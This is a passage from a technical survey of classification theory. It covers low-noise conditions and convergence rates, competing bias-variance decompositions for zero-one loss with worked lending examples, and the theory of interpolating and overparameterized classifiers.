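The exponent $a$ measures how quickly inputs thin out near the threshold. Setting $a=0$ assumes nothing. With $a=1$, halving $t$ halves the maximum share of applicants allowed within $t$ of 1/2. In the limit $a=\infty$, no applicant lies within some fixed distance of 1/2, except possibly at 1/2 itself.

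The condition improves the plug-in bound. Write $M$ for the mean squared estimation error and pick a distance $t$. Applicants within $t$ of the threshold contribute at most $2\sqrt{M}\sqrt{C t^{a}}$ to the excess error, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For those further away, a wrong decision requires a miss larger than $t$, so $|f-\tfrac12|\le|\hat f-f|\le(\hat f-f)^2/t$, and their contribution is at most $2M/t$. Choosing $t=M^{1/(2+a)}$ makes the two parts shrink at the same rate, and

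$$\text{excess error}\le C'\,M^{(1+a)/(2+a)},$$

where $C'$ depends only on $C$ and $a$. The power is 1/2 when $a=0$, as in the plain bound, 2/3 when $a=1$, and close to 1 when $a$ is large. The example $f=\tfrac12+x$ has $a=1$, and its excess error does shrink as $M^{2/3}$, so $M$ alone cannot give a better power there.

That example puts all the estimation error at the threshold, where it raises the error rate most. Ordinary estimators spread their errors more evenly. Suppose the estimated probabilities are typically off by $\delta$ everywhere, and errors several times larger are exponentially rare. Then only applicants whose true probabilities are within a few $\delta$ of 1/2 are at real risk of a wrong decision. Their share is of order $\delta^{a}$, and a wrong decision raises the probability of error for each of them by at most an amount of order $\delta$, so the excess error is of order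 $\delta^{1+a}$.

Audibert and Tsybakov proved this for plug-in classifiers that fit a polynomial to the training labels near each input. They also assumed that inputs are not too sparse anywhere in the region they occupy. The typical miss is then $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, and the excess error shrinks as

$$n^{-s(1+a)/(2s+d)} .$$

They also proved that no classifier can improve on this rate in the worst case when $as\le d$. With two derivatives and four variables, raising $a$ from 0 to 1 improves the rate from $n^{-1/4}$ to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the excess error takes four times as much data instead of sixteen. Yang's result is the case $a=0$.

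Earlier work had suggested that no classifier's excess error could shrink faster than $1/n$, and that the excess error of plug-in classifiers generally shrank more slowly than that of rules chosen to make the fewest training mistakes. Audibert and Tsybakov refuted both conjectures, but rates faster than $1/n$ need unusual data. In their example, $f$ equals 1/2 at one point and is lower everywhere else, so the Bayes classifier makes the same decision for every input. If $f$ has at least one derivative and crosses 1/2 inside a region with plenty of data, $a$ cannot exceed 1, and the excess error shrinks at best as fast as the mean squared error. The excess error can shrink exponentially if $f$ stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2, which typically means that a gap with no data separates the inputs where class 1 is more likely from those where class 0 is.

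### Which data sets satisfy it

The exponent is 1 if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is also 1 in a textbook example from Devroye and colleagues, where a student who studies $x$ hours a week passes with probability $x/(c+x)$ and study hours are spread evenly from 0 to $4c$. The curve crosses 1/2 at a slope, so few students have probabilities near 1/2. The exponent is lower when the curve is flat near 1/2. *Beyond Tsybakov* (2025) works through $f(x)=\tfrac12+c\,x^{b}$ with evenly spread inputs, which gives an exponent of $a=1/b$. With $b=3$, many inputs have probabilities close to 1/2 and the exponent is only 1/3.

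Despite its name, the condition allows a lot of label noise. If random noise flips 10% of otherwise predictable labels, $f$ is 0.1 or 0.9 everywhere and the condition holds in its strongest form. It still holds if noise flips 45% of them, although $f$ is then only 0.05 from the threshold and the classifier needs far more data. The condition fails when the two classes are almost equally likely for a large group of inputs.

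Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, cite blurry images and ambiguous text as reasons to allow a few inputs where $f$ is arbitrarily close to 1/2. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, consider even the strongest form of the noise condition reasonable for image classification, where most class probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The condition would be a poor assumption for a bank that settles the clear cases by hand and uses its classifier only for borderline applicants. It is also hard to check, because most data sets have one label per input and $f$ is never observed.

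### Sharper rates from 2025 and 2026

Hanneke and colleagues settled a twenty-year-old question about learners that pick a rule from a fixed set containing the Bayes classifier. The best possible excess error is of order $(D/n)^{(1+a)/(2+a)}$, where $D$ is the set's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Earlier upper bounds had an extra logarithmic factor, which Hanneke and colleagues removed with an algorithm that divides the inputs into regions by noise level and controls the errors in each.

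In *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin*, Yang, Shafaei and Lan (2026) derived rates for nearest-neighbour classifiers that lie between the polynomial rates of the ordinary condition and the exponential rate of its strongest form. They assume that the share of inputs with $f$ within $t$ of 1/2 is at most a constant times $\exp(-\gamma t^{-b})$, so $f$ can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, but inputs where it is very close are extremely rare. If the data are effectively two-dimensional, $f$ has bounded steepness and $b=4$, the excess error shrinks as $\exp(-c\sqrt n)$ for some constant $c$, provided the number of neighbours grows suitably with $n$.

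In a simulation in *Fast rates for the classification of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2026), the task was to tell apart two kinds of random path that drift back towards different levels. With sample size $n$, the root mean squared error of the estimated parameters shrank as $n^{-1/2}$ and the excess classification error as $1/n$, so 100 times as much data cut the first by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. For decision trees, *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) proves that the part of the excess error due to limited data shrinks faster when fewer inputs lie near the decision boundary.

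Zhang and colleagues proved a matching result for the neural network that minimises hinge loss on the training set within a chosen class of networks. Hinge loss penalises scores that are on the wrong side of the threshold or too close to it. When $f$ is smooth in $d$ variables, the excess error of this network shrinks as $n^{-(1+a)s/((2+a)s+d)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and no classifier can do better in the worst case. With two derivatives, four variables and $a=1$, this rate is $n^{-2/5}$, which is slower than the $n^{-1/2}$ above because they allow regions where inputs are very sparse. In earlier work they had found that the low-noise condition generally does not speed up convergence in cross-entropy, the loss on which most classifiers train. Having few inputs with probabilities near 1/2 makes the right class easier to find, but it does not make the probabilities easier to estimate.

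## Definitions of bias and variance for zero-one loss

Friedman's formula and the plug-in bound start from estimated probabilities, but many classifiers return only a class. People who use these classifiers still want to know whether the mistakes come from bias, which calls for a more flexible learner, or from variance, which calls for a more stable one. In the 1990s researchers also wanted to explain why bagging and boosting (which trains each new classifier mainly on the cases that earlier ones got wrong) so often beat a single classifier. Between 1995 and 2003 they published at least six definitions of bias and variance that use only the predicted classes, and these definitions disagree.

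James traced the disagreement to a coincidence in squared loss, where several ways of computing the variance always give the same number. Under zero-one loss, they can give different numbers. Suppose an applicant's true probability of repayment is 0.8, and a learner predicts repayment on 60% of training sets. Its error rate is $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.8=0.44$. If it predicts repayment on only 40% of training sets, the error rate is 0.56.

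| Way of computing the variance | Repayment on 60% of training sets | Repayment on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss between the predictions and the most frequent prediction | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Loss of the predictions against the Bayes decision, minus the loss of the most frequent prediction against it | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Loss of the predictions against the actual outcome, minus the loss of the most frequent prediction against it | 0.24 | −0.24 |

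Regression theory doesn't determine which row is the right generalisation. The top row measures scatter and is never negative, but adding it to a bias term doesn't give the error rate. The bottom row does add up with a bias term to the error rate, but it can be negative and depends on the outcomes as well as the learner.

### Three early definitions

Kong and Dietterich (1995) proposed the first definitions of bias and variance for zero-one loss in *Error-Correcting Output Coding Corrects Bias and Variance*. Dietterich and Kong explain them in detail in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*. An input has a bias of 1 if the learner misclassifies it for more than half of all training sets, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is its error rate minus its bias. Dietterich and Kong trained the decision-tree program C4.5 on 200 simulated training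 sets of 200 examples each and tested every tree on a grid of 22,801 points. The average tree misclassified 536 points. More than half of the trees misclassified each of 297 points, so they attributed 297 errors to bias and the remaining 239 to variance.

For the applicant above, this definition gives a bias of 0 and a variance of 0.44 in the 60% case. In the 40% case the bias is 1 and the variance is −0.44, which is hard to interpret as an amount of scatter. The definition also assumes that every input has one correct class. When labels are noisy, it gives the Bayes classifier a variance of 0.2 for this applicant, although that classifier never changes its prediction. If three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the Bayes classifier is wrong 60% of the time, so it gets a bias of 1.

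Negative variance was one reason for the alternative that Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, put forward. With two classes coded as 0 and 1, zero-one loss equals the squared difference between the predicted class and the true one, so the squared-loss decomposition applies directly. If the learner predicts class 1 on a share $q$ of training sets, then

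$$\text{error rate}=\underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(f-q)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

When the learner predicts repayment on 60% of training sets, the decomposition gives $0.16+0.04+0.24=0.44$. All three terms are non-negative, and they always sum to the expected error rate. The drawback is that the bias measures how closely $q$ matches $f$, and a good classifier need not match the two. The Bayes classifier always predicts repayment here, so $q=1$ and its squared bias is 0.04. A learner that predicts repayment on 80% of training sets has zero bias, but its error rate is 0.32, against 0.20 for the Bayes classifier.

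Kohavi and Wolpert also found that estimating these terms from observed frequencies gives biased results. With only ten training sets, the observed share varies around 0.6, which adds $0.24/10=0.024$ on average to an estimated squared bias that should be 0.04. Kohavi and Wolpert gave a correction, but Domingos points out that the corrected estimate can be negative.

Leo Breiman, who invented bagging, published another definition in 1996. Under this definition, excess error is variance at inputs where the learner's most frequent prediction is the Bayes class, and bias at all other inputs. The Bayes classifier then has neither bias nor variance, and the two terms always sum to the excess error.

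In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, Domingos objected that Breiman defined the terms only for the whole set of inputs, not for a single input, and that the variance can be zero while the predictions fluctuate. If we apply Breiman's rule to the single applicant anyway, the whole excess error of 0.36 in the 40% case counts as bias and the variance is 0, although the learner's prediction differs from its most common one on 40% of training sets.

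| Definition | 60% case, error 0.44 (noise + bias + variance) | 40% case, error 0.56 (noise + bias + variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and Dietterich | no noise term; 0 + 0.44 | no noise term; 1 − 0.44 |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.24 | 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.24 |
| Breiman | 0.20 + 0 + 0.24 | 0.20 + 0.36 + 0 |
| Domingos | 0.04 + 0 + 0.40 | −0.04 + 1 − 0.40 |

The choice of definition can change whether bias or variance appears to be the larger source of error. James simulated a problem with 26 classes and trained decision trees on 100 training sets with ten examples per class. The trees were wrong 33.5% of the time, and the Bayes error was 23.1%. Kong and Dietterich's definition attributes 32.2 points of the error to bias and 1.3 to variance, mainly because it counts the Bayes error as bias. Kohavi and Wolpert's definition gives 1.8 points of bias and 16.8 of variance, and Breiman's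 gives 1.6 and 8.8. Someone deciding whether to grow larger trees would reach opposite conclusions using Kong and Dietterich's definition and using either of the other two.

The definitions can also disagree when there is little noise. In *ARC-LH* (1996), Leisch and Hornik trained small neural networks on a simulated two-class problem with a Bayes error of only 1.2%. The networks were wrong 18.6% of the time. By Breiman's definition, bias contributed 9.2 percentage points and variance 8.3. By Kong and Dietterich's, bias contributed 13.8 and variance 4.8. The networks usually chose the wrong class on 13.8% of inputs, but individual networks still got at least a quarter of those inputs right. Kong and Dietterich count each of those inputs as a full error in the bias, then subtract the individual networks' correct answers from the variance.

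### Domingos's decomposition

Domingos defined noise, bias and variance the same way for every loss and then worked out how they combine. The definitions use two reference predictions at each input. The optimal prediction minimizes expected loss against the outcome, and the main prediction minimizes average loss against the predictions the learner makes on all possible training sets. Under squared loss, these are the average outcome and the average prediction. Under zero-one loss, they are the Bayes decision $y_B$ and the most frequently predicted class $y_m$.

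Noise is the average loss between the outcome and the optimal prediction, bias is the loss between the optimal prediction and the main prediction, and variance is the average loss between the main prediction and the individual predictions. For squared loss, these definitions give the usual decomposition. For zero-one loss with two classes, the noise $N$ is the smaller of $f$ and $1-f$. The bias $B$ is 0 if the main prediction is the Bayes class and 1 if it isn't. The variance $V$ is the share of training sets on which the learner's prediction differs from the main prediction.

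To combine them, start from the earlier formula for the error rate at one input, which is the Bayes error plus $|2f-1|$ times the chance of disagreeing with the Bayes classifier. Let $p$ be the share of training sets on which the learner predicts the Bayes class, so that it disagrees on a share $1-p$. Since $|2f-1|=1-2N$, the formula becomes

$$\Pr(\text{error})=N+(1-2N)(1-p)=(2p-1)N+(1-p).$$

If the main prediction is the Bayes class, every departure from it is a disagreement, so $1-p=V$. If the main prediction is the other class, every departure from it lands on the Bayes class, so $1-p=1-V$. Both cases fit in one expression, $1-p=B+(1-2B)V$, and therefore

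$$\Pr(\text{error})=c_1N+B+c_2V,\qquad c_1=2p-1,\qquad c_2=1-2B.$$

The multiplier $c_2$ is $+1$ where the main prediction is right and $-1$ where it is wrong. In the 60% case, $c_1=0.2$, $B=0$ and $c_2=1$, so the error rate is $0.2\times0.2+0+0.4=0.44$. In the 40% case, $c_1=-0.2$, $B=1$ and $c_2=-1$, so the error rate is $-0.04+1-0.4=0.56$. Variance is 0.4 in both cases, but it is subtracted in the 40% case. Kong and Dietterich included that minus sign in the variance itself, while Domingos's decomposition explains that it arises because the main prediction is wrong.

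The negative $c_1$ led Domingos to remark that noise can in principle help a classifier. If the applicant were certain to repay, a learner that predicts repayment on 40% of training sets would be wrong 60% of the time. With a repayment probability of 0.8, it is wrong only 56% of the time, because some of the applicants it wrongly expects to default do default by chance. The formula holds $p$ fixed, but noisier training labels would usually change $p$ as well.

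The average of the last term over all inputs is the net variance, $E[(1-2B)V]$, which adds the variance on inputs where the main prediction is right and subtracts it where the main prediction is wrong. If three quarters of a bank's applicants resemble the 60% case and the rest resemble the 40% case, the average variance is 0.4 but the net variance is $0.75\times0.4-0.25\times0.4=0.2$.

### Does classification tolerate variance better?

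Domingos concluded from the net variance that variance raises zero-one loss much less than it would in a purely additive decomposition, because the harm on some inputs is partly offset by a gain on others. This would help explain why unstable learners such as decision trees classify well even with little data. After measuring bias and variance in decision trees on 30 benchmark data sets, Domingos also suggested that high-variance settings may suit classification better than regression, but those experiments covered only classification.

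However, the cancellation requires inputs where the learner usually picks the wrong class. With two classes, $V$ can't exceed 1/2, so at such an input without noise, the learner is wrong at least half the time, however much it varies. The net variance can be small because the learner varies little or because it is usually wrong at many inputs. Distinguishing these cases requires separate variance figures for inputs where the learner is usually right and inputs where it is usually wrong.

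In the first example, the five estimates of a true probability of 0.8 are scattered but all above 1/2, so their zero-one variance is 0. Domingos's $V$ becomes positive only when some predictions change class. Friedman's boundary bias covers estimates that vary without changing the predicted class, so the case for overfitting being less harmful in classification doesn't rest on the cancellation alone.

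With more than two classes the cancellation weakens. When the main prediction is wrong, a departure from it helps only if it lands on the Bayes class, and it may land on another wrong class instead. The multiplier at such inputs becomes

$$c_2=-\Pr(\hat y=y_B\mid\hat y\neq y_m),$$

while it stays at $+1$ where the main prediction is right. Suppose labels have no noise, the main prediction is wrong, $V=0.4$, and departures spread evenly over the other classes. The error rate at that input is 0.6 with two classes, 0.8 with three and 0.96 with eleven. Variance costs as much as before on the inputs where the learner is usually right, and it recovers almost nothing on the rest. Domingos therefore expected the best number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier to be smaller, which usually means more variance, in problems with fewer classes. This holds only if other things are equal, and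 adding classes usually changes the bias and the variance too.

The noise multiplier also changes with more than two classes, because when the Bayes class is wrong, a prediction that differs from it can be wrong too. $N+B+V$ is still an upper limit on the error rate for any number of classes, but it can be loose. It is 0.6 in the 60% case, where the true error rate is 0.44, and 1.6 in the 40% case, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

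Domingos also extended the two-class formula to unequal costs. Suppose lending to a defaulter costs a bank 4 and refusing a reliable borrower costs it 1. Where the main decision is wrong, each departure from it saves 4 if the bank should refuse and 1 if it should lend, before allowing for noise. Domingos left open whether the formula works for unequal costs with more than two classes.

### The link with voting margins

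When several classifiers vote, the voting margin is the share of votes for the correct class minus the share for the wrong one. It is positive when the majority is right, and close to 1 when nearly all the classifiers are. Robert Schapire and colleagues showed in 1997 that the distribution of margins on the training examples limits how often the vote is wrong on new cases. They used this to explain why boosting works, while Breiman preferred to explain it through bias and variance.

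Domingos connected the two accounts by treating the resampled training sets of the voters as the set over which to compute $B$ and $V$. The majority vote is then the main prediction, and for two classes

$$\text{voting margin}=\pm(1-2B)(1-2V),$$

with a plus sign if the true label is the Bayes class and a minus sign if it isn't. If 60 of 100 trees predict repayment and the applicant repays, then $B=0$, $V=0.4$ and the margin is 0.2. If only 40 predict it, $B=1$ and the margin is −0.2. The identity holds because the noise multiplier $2p-1$ in the decomposition is itself a voting margin, measured against the Bayes class.

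Raising the margins can therefore mean reducing the number of inputs where the vote goes against the Bayes class, reducing variance where the vote agrees with it, or increasing variance where it doesn't. Domingos argued that studies of boosting that didn't separate these changes had trouble finding a consistent effect on variance. Either side can use the identity to restate the other's results, but it is only algebra, so it can't show which of these changes boosting makes or why they would carry over to new cases.

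### Variance and the effect of variance

James started from rules that any definition should satisfy. It must reduce to the usual definition for squared loss. The variance must depend only on the learner's predictions and be zero only if they never change. The bias must depend only on the central values of the outcomes and the predictions. These rules lead to the same bias and variance as Domingos's, but in general, terms that satisfy them can't also add up to the error rate, so James defined separate quantities that do.

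The systematic effect is the increase in the error rate from always using the main prediction instead of the Bayes decision. The variance effect is the further change from using the learner's actual, varying predictions instead of the main one. Together with the Bayes error they always sum to the error rate:

- In the 60% case, the systematic effect is 0 and the variance effect is 0.24, so the error rate is $0.20+0+0.24=0.44$.
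- In the 40% case, they are 0.60 and −0.24, so the error rate is $0.20+0.60-0.24=0.56$.

Robert Tibshirani proposed almost the same split in 1996, calling the variance effect the "aggregation effect". Domingos objected that Tibshirani also defined a variance but did not use it in the split. James deliberately separates variance from the variance effect, because a learner's predictions can vary a great deal without adding much error.

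For two classes the two schemes are closely related. James noticed that Domingos's $c_1$ equals $(1-2B)(1-2V)$, so that bias, variance and noise multiply each other. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

$$\Pr(\text{error})=N+\underbrace{(1-2N)B}_{\text{systematic effect}}+\underbrace{(1-2N)(1-2B)V}_{\text{variance effect}}.$$

In the 60% case, Domingos's variance term is 0.40, but variance raises the error rate by only $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, because a changed decision sometimes happens to match a noisy label. Net variance therefore overstates the effect of variance when labels are noisy.

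With three classes, Domingos's variance term can be negative even when variance raises the error rate. In James's example, two learners each have a variance of 0.5 around the same wrong class. When they predict another class, the first mostly predicts the best class and the second mostly predicts the worst. Domingos's multiplier is −0.8 for the first learner and −0.2 for the second, so both variance terms are negative. But variance raises the second learner's error rate from 60% to 71%, and the increase appears in the weighted noise, which rises from −0.40 to −0.19. The variance effect is the better measure of whether variance reduces accuracy.

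Across the data sets that James examined, the median correlation was 81% between variance and the variance effect, and 97% between bias and the systematic effect.

Estimating the noise matters more. Many studies assume it is zero and so count the Bayes error as bias. On a dermatology data set, James estimated the noise by comparing each label with its nearest neighbours' labels. For trees with ten leaves, he found a systematic effect of 2.3 points and a variance effect of 2.9, which suggests using smaller trees. Setting the noise to zero raises the systematic effect to 4.3, which suggests using larger trees.

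### Which losses have a clean decomposition

*A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* still found no generally accepted framework in 2021. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, explains why by asking which losses can have what researchers call a clean decomposition. For a loss $\ell$, outcomes $T$ and predictions $Y$, it has the form

$$E\,\ell(T,Y)=\underbrace{E\,\ell(T,t_0)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\ell(t_0,y_0)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{E\,\ell(y_0,Y)}_{\text{variance}},$$

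where $t_0$ is the central outcome and $y_0$ the central prediction. It has to hold for every distribution of outcomes and predictions. The noise can't depend on the predictions, the variance can't depend on the outcomes, and no multipliers may appear. Domingos's version fails because $c_2$ depends on the Bayes class. James's effects fail because the variance effect depends on the outcomes.

Squared loss and cross-entropy both pass. They belong to the Bregman divergences, each of which comes from a strictly convex curve $A$:

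$$\ell(t,y)=A(t)-A(y)-A'(y)(t-y).$$

This loss is the gap at $t$ between the curve $A$ and its tangent at $y$. The curve $A(u)=u^2$ gives squared error, $(t-y)^2$, and $A(u)=u\ln u+(1-u)\ln(1-u)$ gives cross-entropy when the outcome $t$ is 0 or 1.

When the formula is multiplied out, $t$ and $y$ occur together only in the product $-A'(y)\,t$. Averaging over the predictions turns this into $-E[A'(Y)]\,t$, so the predictions interact with the outcome only through $E[A'(Y)]$. If a single prediction $y_0$ satisfies $A'(y_0)=E[A'(Y)]$, the average loss differs from the loss of $y_0$ by an amount that doesn't depend on the outcome, and this difference can serve as the variance. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof of this known result.

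Heskes proved the converse. If a continuous, non-negative loss is zero only when prediction and outcome are equal, and it has a clean decomposition, then it must be a Bregman divergence, possibly after an invertible change of scale applied to both prediction and outcome. The proof takes two equally likely predictions and shifts both slightly so that their centre $y_0$ stays fixed. The bias doesn't change, so the expected loss and the variance must change by the same amount for every outcome $t$. This is possible only if $t$ and the prediction $y$ interact through products of a function of $t$ and a function of $y$. Requiring the loss to be zero only for exact predictions then leaves these generalised Bregman divergences. The only symmetric loss among them is squared distance, again up to a change of scale.

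Heskes concludes that zero-one loss can't have a clean decomposition. The theorem assumes a continuous loss, so it doesn't strictly cover zero-one loss, which jumps from 0 to 1, but a direct check gives the same answer. Suppose labels have no noise and, on 60% of training sets, a learner predicts that the applicant will repay. The error rate is 0.4 if the applicant repays and 0.6 if the applicant defaults. The variance must be the same in both cases, so the two bias terms would have to differ by 0.2. But the bias is a zero-one loss between two classes, so the bias terms can differ only by 0 or 1.

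Kohavi and Wolpert avoid this by letting the central prediction be 0.6, which isn't a class. Squared loss then gives $0.16+0.24=0.40$ for an applicant who repays and $0.36+0.24=0.60$ for one who defaults. Their decomposition is the additive one for squared loss, applied to predictions of 0 and 1. It assigns bias to the Bayes classifier because squared loss compares shares of predictions with probabilities.

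### What remains usable for classifiers

James's effects and Domingos's split of the variance still describe where mistakes come from, but the variance is not a property of the learner alone. Separating bias and variance cleanly requires decomposing the loss used in training instead of the error rate.

Wood, Mu and Brown (2022), in *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, studied classifiers that output a score whose sign gives the class. The loss depends on $v$, the score multiplied by a label of $+1$ or $-1$. For strictly convex, differentiable losses of this kind, they proved that a bias-variance decomposition around the average score, with a variance that doesn't depend on the label, exists if and only if the slopes of the loss at $v$ and $-v$ add up to the same constant for every $v$. The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-v})$, meets this condition because its slopes add up to −1. The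 exponential loss used by the boosting method AdaBoost doesn't. Its expected value still splits into the loss of the average score and a non-negative remainder, but the remainder depends on the label. An older decomposition by Buja and colleagues also works for the exponential loss if the scores are first converted into probabilities, which boosted classifiers often estimate badly.

Even a clean decomposition may have a central prediction that the learner cannot produce. For example, the average of many one-split decision trees is usually not a one-split tree, so no one-split tree could achieve the "bias" alone. A decomposition of cross-entropy also does not describe the error rate, which can behave very differently.

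Suppose two equally likely training sets give estimates of 0.6 and 0.9 for the applicant with $f=0.8$. The central prediction for cross-entropy comes from the geometric means, which are $\sqrt{0.6\times0.9}=0.735$ for repayment and $\sqrt{0.4\times0.1}=0.2$ for default. Dividing by their sum, 0.935, gives a central probability of repayment of 0.786. The variance is $-\ln0.935=0.067$, the bias is 0.001 and the noise is 0.500, which add up to the expected cross-entropy of 0.568. Variance accounts for about 12% of this loss. Both estimates are above 1/2, so both classifiers predict repayment, the zero-one variance is 0 and the error rate is 0.20, the Bayes error.

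## Theory of models that fit every training label

Interpolating models fit every training label, including the noise, so they are a natural place to check whether classification tolerates overfitting better than regression does. The oldest interpolating method shows almost no difference between the two.

The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives a new applicant the outcome of the most similar past applicant. Each past applicant is their own nearest neighbour, so the rule makes no training mistakes. As the bank's file grows, the nearest neighbour becomes so similar to the new applicant that both have practically the same repayment probability $f$. Their outcomes are then independent draws with the same probability, so they differ with probability $2f(1-f)$. For $f=0.9$ the rule is wrong 18% of the time, against a Bayes error of 10%. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that the limiting error is at most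 twice the Bayes error. Belkin's *Fit without fear* (2021) suggests that statisticians dismissed the rule as an aberration because of this high excess error.

Under squared loss, the limiting error is exactly twice the noise variance, as in Curth's result for fresh outcomes at the training inputs. For 0/1 labels with $f=0.9$, that is $2\times0.09=0.18$, the same as the error rate.

Interpolation therefore multiplies the unavoidable squared error by 2 and the unavoidable error rate by 1.8, or by 1.98 when $f=0.99$. The error-rate factor is much lower only when outcomes are close to a coin toss, where the Bayes error is already near its maximum of 1/2. Thresholding helps classification little here because the rule's estimates are always 0 or 1.

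### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sorted learning methods by what happens to their error on new cases as noisy training data grow without limit. For two equally common classes, the definitions are:

| Type | Squared error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | falls to the noise variance | falls to the Bayes error |
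| Tempered | settles at a finite level above the noise variance | settles between the Bayes error and 1/2 |
| Catastrophic | grows without limit | reaches 1/2, the same as guessing |

With $K$ classes, random guessing is wrong with probability $1-1/K$, instead of the 1/2 for two classes. The one-nearest-neighbour rule is tempered under both losses, as were the neural networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained to fit noisy labels.

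Other interpolating methods are benign under both losses. One averages several neighbours with weights that grow without limit as the distance to a neighbour shrinks to zero, so the prediction passes through every training label but returns to a sensible local average a short distance away. *Statistical Optimality of Interpolated Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2018) proves that such a method can reach the best possible convergence rate in squared error and, under the low-noise condition, in error rate. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) analyses a second scheme, which divides the input space into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) with training points at the corners and interpolates linearly inside each. This scheme is tempered, but Mallinar and colleagues note that its excess error shrinks exponentially as the number of input variables grows.

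Kernel regression can fall into any of the three categories. It predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, measured by a function called a kernel. A kernel can be described as a list of patterns, usually ordered from smooth to wiggly, each with its own weight. Mallinar and colleagues found that the category depends on how fast these weights decline. If the $i$-th weight is $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, and the method interpolates labels with noise variance $\tau^2$, the mean squared error tends to $\alpha\tau^2$. Interpolation is benign if the weights decline just slowly enough, and catastrophic if they decline much faster than any power of $i$, as they do for the common Gaussian kernel. Adding a fixed ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients and prevents interpolation, makes the method benign.

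The Laplace kernel, another common kernel, has $\alpha=(d+1)/d$ with $d$ input variables. With ten variables, the test error of interpolation is only about 10% above the noise variance. The constant is approximate because the derivation treats the kernel's patterns as normally distributed. With one variable, the formula gives a test error of $2\tau^2$, but the method then approaches joining the training points with straight lines, for which a direct calculation gives $\tfrac53\tau^2$, which is also tempered.

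The plug-in bound implies that if overfitting is benign for a method's probability estimates under squared loss, it is also benign for the resulting classifications. Regression and classification can therefore differ only when classification succeeds and regression fails.

### A linear model with more features than examples

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, found a mismatch between regression error and classification error in a model simple enough to calculate both. In a lending example, a bank has $n$ past applicants, each with $d$ independent, normally distributed features with mean zero, where $n<d$. The true quantity $Z$, such as next year's surplus (positive) or shortfall (negative), is a weighted sum of the features. In the regression task, the bank sees $Z$ exactly for each past applicant. In the classification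 task, it sees only the sign of $Z$, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and chance may flip some of the signs.

With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent on squared loss reaches this solution when all coefficients start at zero. Muthukumar and colleagues used this interpolator for both tasks, testing it against the true $Z$ in regression and the sign of the true $Z$ in classification, so noise in new outcomes doesn't add to the measured error.

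The support vector machine is the usual alternative to squared loss for training a linear classifier. Like the interpolator, it picks the smallest coefficients that meet its constraints. It requires each training example to score at least 1 on the correct side of zero, while the interpolator requires a score of exactly 1. The examples that score exactly 1 under the support vector machine are its support vectors, so if every example is a support vector, the two methods give the same classifier.

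This happens when there are enough features. Let $\Phi$ be the table of training features, with one row per applicant, and let $y$ be the list of labels. The interpolator's coefficients are

$$\Phi^\top c,\qquad c=(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}y .$$

The coefficients $c_i$ are also the support vector machine's coefficients if each $c_i$ has the same sign as its label $y_i$. Each entry of $\Phi\Phi^\top$ measures how similar two applicants are. If all features have variance 1, each applicant's similarity to themselves is about $d$, while the similarity between two different applicants is about $\sqrt d$ in size, positive or negative. For large $d$, $\Phi\Phi^\top$ is therefore close to $d$ times the identity matrix, so $c_i\approx y_i/d$, which has the same sign as $y_i$.

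Muthukumar and colleagues proved that, with $n$ training examples and $d$ independent Gaussian features of equal variance, every example becomes a support vector with probability at least $1-2/n$ if $d>10\,n\ln n+n-1$. For 100 training examples, that is about 4,700 features. Their condition for features of unequal variance is much stricter than it needs to be. In a simulation with 529 examples and 12,167 features, every example became a support vector in settings that the theorem doesn't cover.

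Gradient descent on logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, leads to the support vector machine when the training classes are separable. With enough features, training on squared loss, logistic loss or the support vector machine's hinge loss produces the same decisions. Any difference between regression and classification must then come from how predictions are scored at test time or from the information in the training labels.

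The equivalence also weakens a traditional explanation, that such classifiers work because they keep training examples far from the decision boundary. Muthukumar and colleagues used 32 training examples and increased the number of features in two families. The distance to the boundary, measured relative to the size of the coefficients, grew in both families, but the error rate on new cases rose in one and fell in the other. The standard error bound based on this distance was always above 1, the highest possible error rate, so it was uninformative.

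### Survival and contamination

Suppose $Z$ depends on just one of the features, scaled so that $Z$ has variance 1. The fitted model gives this feature some coefficient, usually too small, and also gives small coefficients to irrelevant features that happened to help fit the training data. For a new applicant the prediction is

$$\hat Z=\mathrm{SU}\cdot Z+\mathrm{CN}\cdot V,$$

where $V$ is a standard normal variable independent of $Z$. Survival, SU, is the share of the true signal that the model keeps. Contamination, CN, is the standard deviation of what the irrelevant features add.

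The prediction error is $Z-\hat Z=(1-\mathrm{SU})Z-\mathrm{CN}\cdot V$. Since $Z$ and $V$ are independent with variance 1,

$$\text{mean squared error}=(1-\mathrm{SU})^2+\mathrm{CN}^2 .$$

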